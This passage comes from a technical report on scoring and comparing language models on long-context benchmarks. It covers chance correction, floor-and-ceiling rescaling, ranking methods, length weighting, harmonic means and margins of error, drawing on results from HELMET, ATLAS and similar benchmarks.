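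Suppose B still leads on summaries, by 60 to 52. The next step is to ask the multiple-choice questions again without their options, using the same documents, cut in the same place. This works only for questions with one clear answer, such as the date of the builder's notice. The tester should compare the models on this smaller set in both formats, since dropping the unsuitable questions could by itself change which model leads. A judge model can compare the written answers with the answer key.

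| Result without options | Model A | Model B | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loses its lead | 58 | 70 | The options had helped A more than B |
| A keeps its lead | 71 | 62 | A is better at finding facts |

In the second case, the tester still has to rule out luck. Two models given the same questions often get the same ones right, so it is best to look only at the questions where they differ. With 200 questions, a nine-point lead might mean that A alone was right on 29 and B alone on 11. The margin of error is then about six points, so A's lead is probably real. If the tester treated the scores as separate samples, the margin would be about nine points and the result would be in doubt.

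A lead that remains after all this is good evidence that the models' abilities differ, but it doesn't show exactly what A is doing worse in its summaries. If A's summaries keep leaving out the judge's order on page 60, for example, the tester can ask A what the judge ordered to find out whether it missed the order when reading.

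## Putting different scores on one scale

In the last example, model A led by nine points at finding facts and model B led by eight points on summaries. We can't conclude that A's advantage is larger, because a point on one metric isn't worth the same as a point on another.

A score of 50 means different things on different metrics. A model can get 50 on a two-way choice by guessing, but a ROUGE-L score of 50 would be exceptional for a summary. In LooGLE, the highest average ROUGE-L score for summaries of research papers was 28.9, and the judge model gave those same summaries 86.8 out of 100. On BERTScore, 50 is close to complete failure. Li and colleagues report a BERTScore of 50.3 for a version of Llama 2 whose answers the judge accepted only 4 percent of the time.

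Averaging such scores is nevertheless common. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) ranked 11 models by the plain average of five scores: two for short answers, one for multiple choice, one for finding a repeated request in a long conversation, and ROUGE-L for summaries of novels. The best and worst models were 35 points apart on the harder short-answer task but only 6.6 points apart on summaries. The gap in summary scores therefore changes a model's average by at most 1.3 points, too little to change most of the ranking.

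### Correcting for chance

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance *c* of being right each time. Its score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*. Solving for *k* gives

chance-corrected score = (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

Scores can be corrected for chance so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is unchanged. A score of 50 percent then becomes 33 with four answer options and 0 with two. On LongBench v2, which has four options, o1-preview's score falls from 57.7 to 43.6 and Llama 3.1 8B's falls from 30.0 to 6.7. The same formula converts pairwise accuracy to Kendall's tau.

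Real models can also have partial knowledge. A model that can always rule out two of the four options, but never decide between the other two, also scores 50 percent and gets a corrected score of 33. A positive corrected score doesn't prove that a model has read anything, either. Always answering C on LongBench v2 would earn about the same corrected score as Llama's 6.7.

The correction enlarges margins of error as well as differences between scores, so LongBench v2's margin grows from about four points to nearly six. Scores below chance become negative, and testers should leave them negative. Llama 3.2 3B's 2.2 percent on multiple choice, which came from a bad prompt and a bad answer-reading program, would become −30. Rounding it up to 0 would make it look as if the model didn't know the answers, when the fault was technical.

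Chance correction also doesn't remove the credit a model gets for answers it already knew. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) asked six frontier models questions about document collections without showing them the documents, and told them to guess if unsure. On yes-or-no and other two-choice questions, the models were right more than half the time, so they must have known some of the answers.

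### Using a floor and a ceiling

To remove prior knowledge as well, the tester can replace the chance level with the no-document score:

rescaled score = (score with document − no-document score) / (ceiling − no-document score).

The ceiling is a human score or the best score anyone could get. GPT-4o scored 50.1 on LongBench v2 with the documents and 33.1 without them. Its rescaled score is 25 if the ceiling is 100, and 83 if the ceiling is the human experts' score of 53.7. The experts worked under a time limit, so 83 doesn't mean that GPT-4o gained most of the possible benefit from the documents. Readers can't interpret a rescaled score unless the tester states the ceiling.

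The floor, meaning the score a model gets without documents, depends on the prompt. In *From Crawled to Published* (2025), a model without documents got no answers right on any of the benchmarks when it wasn't pushed to guess. When asked for its best guess, it still scored near zero on Loong, a long-document benchmark. But on questions from KILT, which draws on Wikipedia, its guesses earned most of the score that the full system got with documents. Testers should therefore ask for a guess, or they will set the floor too low and credit reading for what the model remembered.

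Generated text needs a floor even more than multiple choice does. For AcademicEval, Zhang and colleagues had two models write the abstract of a research paper, once from its title and body and once from the title alone:

| Model | BERTScore, title and body | BERTScore, title only | ROUGE-L, title and body | ROUGE-L, title only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 62.4 | 57.4 | 25.0 | 18.8 |
| Hermes | 62.2 | 56.7 | 26.1 | 19.3 |

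Without the paper, Llama kept 92 percent of its BERTScore and 75 percent of its ROUGE-L, so most of each score did not depend on reading the paper. A title reveals the topic, and abstracts in the same field share many phrases.

Zhang and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, calling the drop sharp and taking it as evidence that the models rely on the text. That is reasonable, because a five-point drop is large when the five models they tested without a search tool were only 2.6 BERTScore points apart on this task. The two readings are compatible if we treat about 57 as the floor and consider only the points above it.

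The ceiling is harder to set. Only a copy of the real abstract would score 100, and with that ceiling Llama's rescaled BERTScore is 12. If a second expert's abstract scored 65 (an invented figure) and we used that as the ceiling, Llama's rescaled score would be 66. We would need experts to write those second abstracts to know whether 12 or 66 is closer to the truth.

For questions with known evidence, the tester can measure a ceiling by giving the model only the passages it needs. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, did this with five open models. On questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several passages, Qwen2.5-14B had an F1 of 0.241 with no evidence, 0.733 with the full context and 0.767 with only the supporting passages. It therefore recovered (0.733 − 0.241) / (0.767 − 0.241), or 94 percent, of what the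 evidence made possible. (Xia averages over groups of similar questions instead, which gives 91 percent.)

The formula fails when the supporting passages don't raise the score, because the denominator is then zero or negative. For the three main models, this happened in 9 or 10 of the 38 groups of HotpotQA questions. All of those groups consisted of comparison questions, which the models already answered well without evidence. Xia leaves these groups out, so the 91 percent covers only questions where the evidence helped. With 500 questions instead of 200, only 3 to 8 of 46 groups failed, which suggests that some of the failures came from having only about five questions per group.

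Rescaled scores can also exceed 1. On a synthetic test, Qwen2.5-14B scored higher with passages from a search tool (0.975) than with the supposedly ideal passages (0.903), giving a score of 1.08. Xia suggests that neighbouring text can help, and caps such values at 1 before averaging but keeps the originals. Publishing both is sensible because a value well above 1 means the ideal-passage score was too low to serve as a ceiling.

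A low rescaled score also doesn't show why a model did badly. In another synthetic test, Xia placed the evidence at ten evenly spaced positions. Qwen2.5-14B recovered 99.9 percent of the possible gain at 4,000 tokens, 59.9 at 8,000, 30.1 at 16,000 and 16.3 at 32,000. Two other models had nearly the same scores at the two longest lengths, and at 32,000 tokens all three did best when the evidence was in the last tenth of the input. The models may have failed to use earlier text, but the scores would look much the same if the software had given them only the last few thousand tokens. Xia set the window to 32,768 tokens, which should have prevented that, but it would be worth checking.

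Comparing models raises one more problem, because each has its own floor and ceiling. *OKBench* (2025) reports accuracy with no context, which gives the floor, and with only the passage that contains the answer, which gives the ceiling. The floor and ceiling were 4.6 and 70.1 percent for Gemma 3 1B, and 17.2 and 89.8 percent for Gemma 3 27B. Suppose both models scored 60 with a long document. Rescaled between their own floors and ceilings, the small model would get 85 and the large one 59. With a shared ceiling of 90, they would get 65 and 59, and the remaining gap would only reflect the large model's higher floor. Comparisons between models therefore need a shared ceiling, though a model's own ceiling is useful for finding out why it fails.

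### Scaling by the other models

Min-max scaling avoids the search for a floor and a ceiling by taking both from the models tested:

rescaled score = (*s* − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

Li and colleagues rescaled the scores in a LooGLE chart so that the best model on each task got 100 and the worst got 40. They did this for readability and showed the original scores in a chart beside it. On calculation questions, GPT-4 with the larger context window got 37.4 percent right, which became 100, while Llama 2 got 1.1 percent right, which became 40. If a new model got 80 percent right, GPT-4's rescaled score would drop from 100 to 68 even though its answers were the same.

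Ranks have the same dependence on the other models. One common form is the mean win rate, the share of the other models that a model beats on each task, averaged over tasks. (It differs from a judge's win rate, which counts individual answers.) Here are seven of Mai and Attia's 11 models under three methods, with the last two columns calculated from their published scores and a tie counted as half a win:

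| Model | Plain average | Min-max | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8 | 94.0 | 92 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.0 | 69.9 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52.7 | 68.9 | 70 |
| Palmyra X5 | 52.5 | 69.2 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51.9 | 69.0 | 72 |
| Nova Premier | 50.0 | 54.0 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46.9 | 53.9 | 49 |

GPT-4.1 ranks first under every method we used. GPT-4.1 mini ranks second on the plain average but fifth on win rate, while Llama 4 Maverick moves from fifth to second. Each task had only 100 items, so the plain averages have a margin of error of roughly three points, and none of these methods can reliably rank the four models behind GPT-4.1.

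With min-max scores, the order of two models can also depend on whether a third is included. Nova Premier is just ahead of Llama 4 Scout in the table, but if we leave out Nova Pro, the weakest of the 11 models, Scout leads by 53.0 to 52.5. Nova Pro had the lowest scores on two tasks, so leaving it out changes how much each point on those tasks counts.

Win rates limit the influence of one extreme score, but they ignore how far apart the scores are. On the long-conversation task, Palmyra scored 25.6, and the next three models scored 21.6, 21.5 and 21.4. Palmyra's 4-point lead over the second model counts for one place, the same as the second model's 0.1-point lead over the third.

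### Measuring the loss from length

A model may score badly on long documents because it is bad at the task at any length. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, try to separate the two. For most of their eight tasks, they mix the article a model needs with unrelated articles until the input reaches a chosen length. They also remove questions that the model can answer without the text. A model's base ability is its average score at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, and at a longer length *l*

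LongScore = (score at *l* − base ability) / base ability.

A LongScore of −0.20 means that the model lost a fifth of its short-text score. These are the results in percent, averaged over lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens:

| Model | Base ability | Average score | Average LongScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 40.7 | −31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4 | 39.8 | −30.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0 | 36.3 | −17.4 |
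| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.7 | 20.4 | −28.8 |

The average score ranks the models in the same order as their base ability, so it is little help in judging how they handle length. Under LongScore, Llama 3.1 8B ranks first and Qwen2.5-14B drops from first to last. Yang and colleagues consider this ranking a more accurate measure of long-context ability.

LongScore can rank a weak model highly. Llama 3.2 1B comes second, although its average score is half that of Qwen2.5-14B. A model that got 5 percent right at every length would have a LongScore of 0 and rank above all four models. Someone with a long court file needs correct answers, so this ranking would be a poor guide for them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, warning that LongScore fluctuates when base ability is low. A three-point error in the long-text score changes LongScore by ten points for Llama 3.2 1B and by five for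 Qwen2.5-14B.

LongScore picks up real differences. On RULER, a synthetic benchmark, Phi-3-medium had a higher average than LWM, 79.1 to 70.8, but LWM lost less relative to its base and scored much higher at 128,000 tokens, 65.0 to 46.1. The raw scores show LWM's lead at 128,000 tokens without any formula, and they also show that Phi-3-medium was still ten points ahead at 64,000. LongScore is better suited to developers, who may want to know whether a change in training reduced how much the model loses on longer inputs.

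LongScore also depends on where a metric's zero lies. If Llama 3 70B's BERTScore on abstracts fell from 62.4 to 57.4 as the input grew, LongScore would show a loss of only 8 percent, even though the model would be doing no better than with the title alone. Similarly, on multiple-choice questions with four options, a fall from 85 to 55 percent is a loss of 35 percent in raw scores but 50 percent after chance correction. The floor-and-ceiling formula avoids this problem because, as Xia shows, adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the result. Testers who want a relative loss should therefore subtract the floor first and always report the base ability alongside the loss.

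### Estimating ability and difficulty together

All the methods so far work best when every model has taken every test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked with 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, fewer than a fifth of the possible combinations. They assume that

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how steeply scores rise with ability. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50 percent. A program searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Because only differences between *C* and *D* matter, Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving one benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

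GPT-4o has an estimated ability of 1.77, and GPT-5 at its high setting has an estimated ability of 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 33 percent for GPT-4o and 88 percent for GPT-5. On a much easier benchmark, both would score near 100 percent, and under the formula a small gap between scores in that range can correspond to a large gap in ability.

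The method assumes that one number can describe a model, which is a poor assumption when testing whether a model reads better than it writes. In Ho and colleagues' own data, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on a test involving images. These deviations can be more informative than the ability estimate.

Their formula also lets scores fall below the chance level, as they note. Without a correction, a model that only guesses gets credit for some ability. A standard correction in exam statistics is *c* + (1 − *c*)σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where *c* is the chance level. BERTScore would need a much higher *c*.

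Splitting a benchmark in two roughly doubles its weight, even though the questions are the same, so entering one long-context benchmark as five separate tests, one for each input length, would give it about five times the weight. The method also needs many models that have taken overlapping sets of tests. Mai and Attia's leaderboard has 55 scores, and the program would have to estimate 19 free values from them, so the results would be much less certain than those of Ho and colleagues.

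### Which rescaling to use

For most long-context tests, scaling scores between a fixed floor and ceiling is better than min-max scaling or ranking, because adding another model to the comparison doesn't change the existing models' scores. Ranks are still useful for checking whether a conclusion depends on the scale. Statistical models that estimate ability and difficulty together suit large collections of results with many missing scores.

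| Type of score | Recommended rescaling | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, yes-or-no questions, putting events in order | Chance correction, with the no-document score beside it | Whether a model knew some answers or narrowed down many |
| Exact match and set-level F1 | None for new documents; floor and ceiling for well-known ones | Prior knowledge, which may still help a user |
| Claim-level F1 and judge marks | Floor from the title alone, ceiling from a second human-written text | Whether human-level work is good enough for the purpose |
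| ROUGE-L and BERTScore | The same floor and ceiling, computed with the same software | Apparent precision, because a few points become the whole scale |
| Judge win rate | None, if every model faces the same opponent | Nothing further, but the score still doesn't show how good the opponent is |
| Pass@1 | None | Nothing further, but patches that almost work still count as 0 |

If testers publish the floor and the ceiling, a reader can reverse chance correction or the floor-and-ceiling formula to recover the original scores, or try a different ceiling. A reader can't recover the original scores from ranks, so a table of ranks should always include them.

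## Combining the scores into one capability profile

Once each score has a known floor and ceiling, a tester can combine the scores. The tester chooses which abilities to test, a metric for each and a range of input lengths, then checks whether any tests overlap, decides how to average the results and works out the margin of error. Any of these choices can change which model ranks first.

### Three published designs

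Chen and colleagues combine scores in the simplest way, by averaging a model's scores over all the items in LongBench Pro. Each of the 25 tasks therefore counts for 4 percent of the total, and each of the six lengths for a sixth. The score for the two summary tasks is half SemSim (closeness of meaning) and half ROUGE-L.

A model can fail at summaries with little effect on its total score. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of 46 models with 73.42. Assuming its summaries averaged 55, a score of zero on them would lower its total to 69.02, which would still rank third.

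Yen and colleagues instead average scores from seven categories at each length. Four of the seven have short answers with a key: synthetic recall (harder versions of the needle test), questions about retrieved passages (RAG), ranking passages by relevance, and in-context learning, where the model learns to label texts from examples in the prompt. The other three are long-document questions, summaries, and answers with citations. Summaries count for a seventh of the average, but they separate the models less than some other categories do because their scores vary less. Among the 22 models in the main results at 128,000 tokens, recall scores ranged from 12.8 to 99.9 and summary scores from 6.6 to 46.4.

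Huang and colleagues published ATLAS in May 2026, with results for 26 models. They sort eight abilities into three groups:

| Group | Ability | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Retrieval | MRCR with eight needles | Exact match |
| Foundational | Aggregation | OOLong-Synth: combining scattered facts | Accuracy, with partial credit for numbers |
| Foundational | Reasoning | GraphWalks | Set-level F1 |
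| Application | Question answering | LOFT: finding the passages that bear on a question | 1 if the top results include all the right passages, otherwise 0 |
| Application | In-context learning | HELMET's labelling tasks | Accuracy |
| Application | Code | LongCodeBench | Accuracy and Pass@1 |
| Application | Memory | AMemBench: facts from long conversations | 1 if the answer starts with the right fact, otherwise 0 |
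| Holistic | Realistic mixed tasks | LongBench v2 and AA-LCR, a set of questions across several documents | Accuracy |

None of these scores measures how well a model writes long texts. The code score also combines answering questions about a repository with fixing bugs, even though GPT-4.1 did very well on the questions and fixed almost no bugs.

### How much each length should count

ATLAS tests the first seven abilities at lengths that double from 8,000 tokens to about a million, except that code starts at 32,000. For each ability, Huang and colleagues take the area under the curve of score against length. If *s*(ℓ) is the score at length ℓ, and the lengths run from ℓ₀ to ℓₙ, then

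AUC = [sum of (ℓᵢ₊₁ − ℓᵢ) × (*s*(ℓᵢ) + *s*(ℓᵢ₊₁)) / 2] / (ℓₙ − ℓ₀).

Each pair of neighbouring scores counts in proportion to the number of tokens between them, so the last doubling, from 512,000 tokens to a million, carries half the weight. The scores at the five lengths up to 128,000 tokens together carry 18 percent.

Huang and colleagues weight the scores so that performance on very long inputs dominates. This suits a user with a million-token archive, but it is a poor guide for our court file of 60,000 tokens, because the score at 64,000 tokens carries less than 5 percent of the weight.

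Results from Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, show how much the weighting can matter. They gave AI agents 15 kinds of task, such as collecting exam dates from emails and course pages into a spreadsheet. The material that the agent had to search grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, while the task stayed the same. The last three columns here are calculated from the scores at all seven lengths:

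| Model | 8,000 tokens | 128,000 | 256,000 | Plain average | Area under the curve | Area, each doubling weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 96.0 | 34.0 | 14.7 | 60.5 | 42.8 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Medium | 72.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 | 51.2 | 40.8 | 53.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 78.7 | 10.7 | 6.7 | 42.7 | 24.2 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 38.3 | 27.8 | 39.5 |

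(Zeng and colleagues give Claude an average of 68.1, which matches its scores only if we leave out the longest length.)

DeepSeek is ahead of Gemini on the plain average but behind it on the area. With only 75 runs per length, these gaps are within the margin of error, but the change in order comes entirely from the weights. Claude leads GPT-5.2 by 9 points on the plain average, 2 on the area and 11 if every doubling counts equally.

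Huang and colleagues tried two other sets of weights for ATLAS, and no model moved more than one place in the ranking. This is limited evidence that the ranking holds under other weights, because even the set that favours short inputs puts more than half of the weight on lengths above 256,000 tokens. Giving each doubling of input length equal weight seems a better default for general use, and testers should publish the score at each length so that readers can choose their own weights.

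ATLAS gives two totals, one for lengths up to 128,000 tokens and one for lengths up to a million. Seven of the 26 models rank at least two places higher or lower on one total than on the other. GPT-5.2 drops from fourth to eighth as its total falls from 73.7 to 58.2. Its retrieval score falls from 88.2 to 47.3 and its question-answering score from 74.9 to 30.5, but it still scores 98.0 on in-context learning. GLM-5's drop from 14th to 16th is less meaningful, because on the shorter lengths it was within half a point of the models ranked 12th, 13th and 15th.

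Long inputs are expensive to test. The full ATLAS needs about 1.7 billion input tokens per model, and the million-token inputs account for roughly 45 percent of them. Testing only at 128,000 tokens costs 14.5 percent as much, and the resulting ranking correlates at 0.977 with the full one. This is good enough for choosing which models to test further. Still, three models rank four places away from where the full test puts them, and testing at one length can't show the length at which a model starts to fail.

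### Checking whether the tests overlap

If two tests rank models in the same order, including both may count one ability twice. Huang and colleagues therefore calculated rank correlations between the seven abilities they test at several context lengths. At lengths up to 128,000 tokens, the average correlation across the 21 pairs of abilities was 0.64, and they conclude that the abilities are broad rather than redundant.

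That conclusion depends heavily on code. Coding scores had a correlation of 0.07 with retrieval scores and 0.17 with reasoning scores, and the six pairs of categories with correlations below 0.5 all include code. The other 15 pairs average 0.78. With 26 models, the true correlation between coding and retrieval could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.45, but it is clearly lower than the 0.86 between retrieval and reasoning, so a coding score can't replace a retrieval score.

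A high correlation isn't always a good reason to drop a test. Removing the memory tests from ATLAS barely changes the ranking (the correlation with the full ranking is 0.998), but then nobody would find out whether a model forgets what users told it. Question-answering and in-context learning scores have a correlation of 0.77 across models, yet GLM-5 lost 81 percent of its question-answering score and none of its in-context learning score when the range of lengths grew from 128,000 tokens to a million.

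A model's score on the foundational group also only partly predicts its score on the application group. At up to 128,000 tokens, the two scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.78 across models, so they share 61 percent of their variance. Judging by the published margins of error, chance in the choice of questions can explain only about 1 percent of the variance. The rest of the unshared variance reflects differences between the tests, including their formats and the abilities they measure.

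Fifteen of the 26 models have ranks at least four places apart on the foundational and application tests. Kimi-K2.6 is 18th on the foundational tests but 6th on the application tests, because it scored 35.6 on retrieval and 95.2 on in-context learning. GPT-5.2 is 3rd on the foundational tests and 12th on the application tests. The two sets of results agree more closely at up to a million tokens, where they share 73 percent of their variance.

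HELMET gives the best evidence that tests with an answer key can't replace tests of writing. It reports that in-context learning and answers with citations correlate poorly with the other categories. Its published scores for 22 models at 128,000 tokens clearly support this for in-context learning, which has a rank correlation of −0.26 with summaries and −0.08 with RAG. Jamba-1.5-Mini scored highest on in-context learning (91.0) but third-lowest on summaries (18.1). Gemini 1.5 Flash came last on in-context learning (28.1) but fifth on summaries (39.4).

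The same scores don't support the claim for citations, which correlate with summaries at 0.85. Yen and colleagues seem to have used more models in their own analysis, which may explain the difference.

Yen and colleagues recommend RAG as a quick test during development because it predicts scores in other categories better than synthetic tests do. Across the 22 models, RAG scores have a correlation of 0.75 with summarization scores, but they are an unreliable guide to how an individual model will summarize. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, ranked 20th on RAG and 7th on summarization.

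### Arithmetic or harmonic mean

Huang and colleagues average the areas within the foundational group to get *B* and within the application group to get *C*. *S* is the average of the two holistic tests. The total is the harmonic mean of the three:

ATLAScore = 3 / (1/*B* + 1/*C* + 1/*S*).

For Claude Opus 4.6 at up to a million tokens, *B* is 77.19, *C* is 63.99 and *S* is 71.72, which gives 70.55.

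As with F1, the harmonic mean stays close to the lowest value. A model with scores of 90, 90 and 30 has an arithmetic mean of 70 and a harmonic mean of 54. (Huang and colleagues give 50.6 for this example, but their formula gives 54.)

*S* is the same in both ATLAS totals because the holistic tests use documents of fixed length. A high *S* can therefore raise the total of a model that fails on longer inputs. For lengths up to a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 has a *B* of 46.4, a *C* of 45.0 and an *S* of 71.0. Its total is 51.9, but would be 45.7 without *S*.

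Replacing the harmonic mean with the arithmetic mean changes no model's rank in ATLAS by more than three places, because the three values are mostly similar in size and tend to rise together. The choice of mean matters far more when one group of scores is much lower than the others, as scores for written answers often are.

### Working out the margin of error

ATLAS includes a margin of error for every total, which makes it more informative than a ranking alone. Huang and colleagues first calculate the margin for each test at each length. For most tests they use the usual formula, 1.96 × √(variance / number of questions).

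The usual formula gives too small a margin of error when several questions share a document. Suppose a tester asks ten questions about each of ten court files, and a model answers 60 of the 100 correctly. The formula gives a margin of about 10 points. But if the model got every question right for six files and every question wrong for the other four, the sample is effectively ten files rather than 100 questions. For such cases, Huang and colleagues use a formula that first adds up each document's deviations from the overall average. Here it gives a margin of 32 points.

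Next they combine the lengths. If the score at length *i* has variance *vᵢ* and weight *αᵢ* in the area, then

variance of AUC = sum of *αᵢ*² × *vᵢ*.

Weighting the lengths unequally makes the area less precise. Most ATLAS abilities have about 100 questions at each of eight lengths, or about 800 in total, but the two longest lengths carry 63 percent of the weight. As a result, the area is only about as precise as an equal-weight average over 390 questions.

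The harmonic mean needs an approximation, known as the delta method. It uses the slope of the formula to estimate how far a small error in each group would move the total *H*:

variance of *H* ≈ (*H*⁴ / 9) × [var(*B*)/*B*⁴ + var(*C*)/*C*⁴ + var(*S*)/*S*⁴].

For Claude Opus 4.6, the margins are 2.12 for *B*, 1.99 for *C* and 3.13 for *S*, which gives 1.42 for the total. *S* contributes half of the variance, partly because AA-LCR has only 100 questions and counts as much as the 503 questions in LongBench v2. Huang and colleagues checked the approximation by simulating 100,000 sets of scores for each model, and the margins matched within half a percent.

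These are the top three models with their margins:

| Model | Up to 128,000 tokens | Up to 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.10 ± 1.50 | 70.55 ± 1.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.83 ± 1.47 | 68.52 ± 1.42 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.63 ± 1.43 | 67.77 ± 1.36 |

Huang and colleagues say that Gemini leads on the shorter range and Claude on the longer one. But the difference between two of these totals has a margin of error of about 2 points. Gemini's lead of 0.7 points could easily be chance, and Claude's lead of 2.0 points is about equal to that margin. Because all the models answered the same questions, comparing them question by question might show whether either lead is real.

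The true margins may be somewhat larger. The formula for the area assumes that the questions at different lengths are independent, but Huang and colleagues made the question-answering test's versions at five of the eight lengths by removing passages from the million-token version. If the same questions recur, a model that gets lucky on them will benefit at several lengths. The margins also leave out the effects of the prompt and of the agent or answer-reading software, which have changed some scores in this report by far more than 2 points.

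### Two models with the same average

HELMET's results for two 2024 models show what a single average can hide. These are their scores at 128,000 tokens:

| Category | Jamba-1.5-Mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic recall | 90.0 | 95.2 |
| RAG | 57.3 | 59.5 |
| Ranking passages | 14.6 | 14.0 |
| In-context learning | 91.0 | 83.9 |
| Long-document questions | 54.2 | 43.2 |
| Answers with citations | 3.1 | 2.9 |
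| Summaries | 18.1 | 27.0 |
| Average of all seven | 46.9 | 46.5 |

Jamba and Llama have about the same average score. Suppose we put the first four categories in a keyed group and the last two in a written group, leaving out long-document questions for now. Both models average 63.2 on the keyed group, but on the written group Jamba averages 10.6 and Llama 15.0. The harmonic mean of the two groups is 18.2 for Jamba and 24.2 for Llama, which puts Llama well ahead.

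Leaving out the long-document questions is a choice, and it favours Llama. Yen and colleagues score these questions in three ways (multiple-choice accuracy, ROUGE and a judge model), so they could reasonably go in either group. The written scores are also much lower than the keyed ones, which could distort the result, so we can repeat the calculation after rescaling. The last two columns use min-max scaling across the 22 models in each category. (A fixed floor and ceiling would be better, but Yen and colleagues don't report no-document scores for all seven categories.)

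| Long-document questions | Jamba | Llama | Jamba, rescaled | Llama, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 18.2 | 24.2 | 27.9 | 40.3 |
| In the keyed group | 18.1 | 23.9 | 28.2 | 40.1 |
| In the written group | 36.0 | 35.2 | 50.4 | 50.3 |

Llama keeps its lead after rescaling and when we add the questions to the keyed group, but loses it when we add them to the written group. Because the result depends on how we classify this one category, the harmonic mean doesn't show that either model is better here.

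The raw harmonic mean also gives the written scores far more influence than the keyed scores. With two groups, the effect of a one-point change in either group's score is inversely proportional to the square of that score. For Jamba, one more point on the written group therefore has (63.2 / 10.6)², or about 36, times the effect of one more point on the keyed group. Few people would choose that weighting deliberately, so anyone who uses a harmonic mean should rescale the scores first and then check whether the ranking holds under reasonable changes to the groups.

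The separate scores are much more useful than a combined one. Llama scored 9 points higher than Jamba on summaries but 11 points lower on answering questions about long documents. Someone choosing between the two to summarize court files should prefer Llama, although its summary score of 27.0 is low enough that a third model may be worth considering.

### Why benchmarks leave out summaries

Huang and colleagues left summaries out of ATLAS because they distrust the available ways of scoring them. They list the omission as a limitation and hope to add open-ended writing later.

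Summaries can also drop out when researchers reuse a benchmark. In *WavePrune*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a change to how models keep track of word positions. The "HELMET" average in their main results covers six categories and omits summaries. Cost may be one reason, since HELMET's summary score needs several calls to a judge model. The average for Qwen3-8B rose from 35.7 to 40.0, mostly through gains in recall and in-context learning. These results can't show whether the model's summaries improved, and in-context learning is an especially poor guide to that.

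Two averages from the same benchmark are also not comparable if one covers six categories and the other seven. In Yen and colleagues' results, leaving out summaries raises Llama 3.1 8B's average over 64,000 and 128,000 tokens from 49.3 to 53.0. That increase, with no change to the model, is nearly as large as the gain Du and colleagues report for Qwen3-8B. Even with the same six categories and lengths, Du and colleagues give Llama an average of only 38.2 before their change, compared with 53.0 in Yen and colleagues' results, perhaps because they used different settings or another version of the model.

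There are good reasons to leave summary scores out of a total. A program that checks answers against a key will give the same score next year, but the provider of the judge model that scores summaries may withdraw it. If an unreliable summary score counts for a seventh of the total, its errors also make the total less reliable. A benchmark with only keyed answers is also easier for other researchers to repeat.

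Token use is a weaker reason, at least for a benchmark the size of ATLAS, which already uses 1.7 billion tokens for each model. Checking the claims in one summary against a short reference takes about 5,000 tokens, so checking 200 summaries would take about a million, less than a thousandth of that total. Even checking 20 claims per summary separately against a 60,000-token court file would add about 14 percent.

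The good reasons for keeping summaries out of the total don't justify leaving a summary score unpublished. If the score has its own row, a change of judge affects only that row, and a reader who distrusts the judge can ignore it. If the score is missing, readers are likely to assume that a model with a high total also summarizes well, which is an unsafe assumption given HELMET's results. Testers should report summaries separately, with the judge's exact version and its agreement with people on a sample. If they haven't checked the judge against people, leaving the score out is reasonable, but they should say in the headline result that it doesn't cover summaries.

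### A template

Here is a profile for one invented model. The margins assume about 200 items for each ability at each length.

| Ability and score | 8,000 tokens | 64,000 | 512,000 | Margin at 512,000 | Without the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyed: finding facts (accuracy, corrected for chance) | 88 | 84 | 75 | ±7 | 12 |
| Keyed: finding every conflicting clause (set-level F1) | 79 | 72 | 55 | ±4 | 0 |
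| Keyed: putting events in order (Kendall's tau) | 81 | 76 | 62 | ±5 | 12 |
| Keyed: fixing bugs (Pass@1) | 40 | 36 | 28 | ±6 | 0 |
| Keyed average | 72 | 67 | 55 | ±3 | 6 |
| Written: summaries (claim-level F1) | 80 | 71 | 51 | ±3 | 14 |
| Written: answers with citations (judge's score) | 64 | 55 | 35 | ±5 | 6 |
| Written average | 72 | 63 | 43 | ±3 | 10 |
| Summary precision: share of claims that are true | 94 | 91 | 86 | ±3 | |
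| Summary recall: share of key facts covered | 70 | 58 | 36 | ±4 | |

Below the table, the tester should give the exact model and judge versions, the prompts, the output limit, and what happens to documents that don't fit in the context window. The tester should also give the rates of refusals, unfinished answers and unreadable answers there.

The template has two averages and no overall score. If a leaderboard needs a single number to sort by, the tester can use the mean of the two averages at a stated length, as long as both averages appear next to it. This model scores 72 on both averages at 8,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, its written average is 12 points below its keyed average, a gap that the mean of 49 would not show on its own.

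The precision and recall rows show that the model's summaries stay mostly true as the input grows but leave out more of the key facts, covering only about a third of them at 512,000 tokens. The middle column applies to the lawyer with the 60,000-token court file. At that length, about nine in ten claims in a summary are true, but the summary leaves out four in ten of the key facts, so the lawyer still has to read the file.
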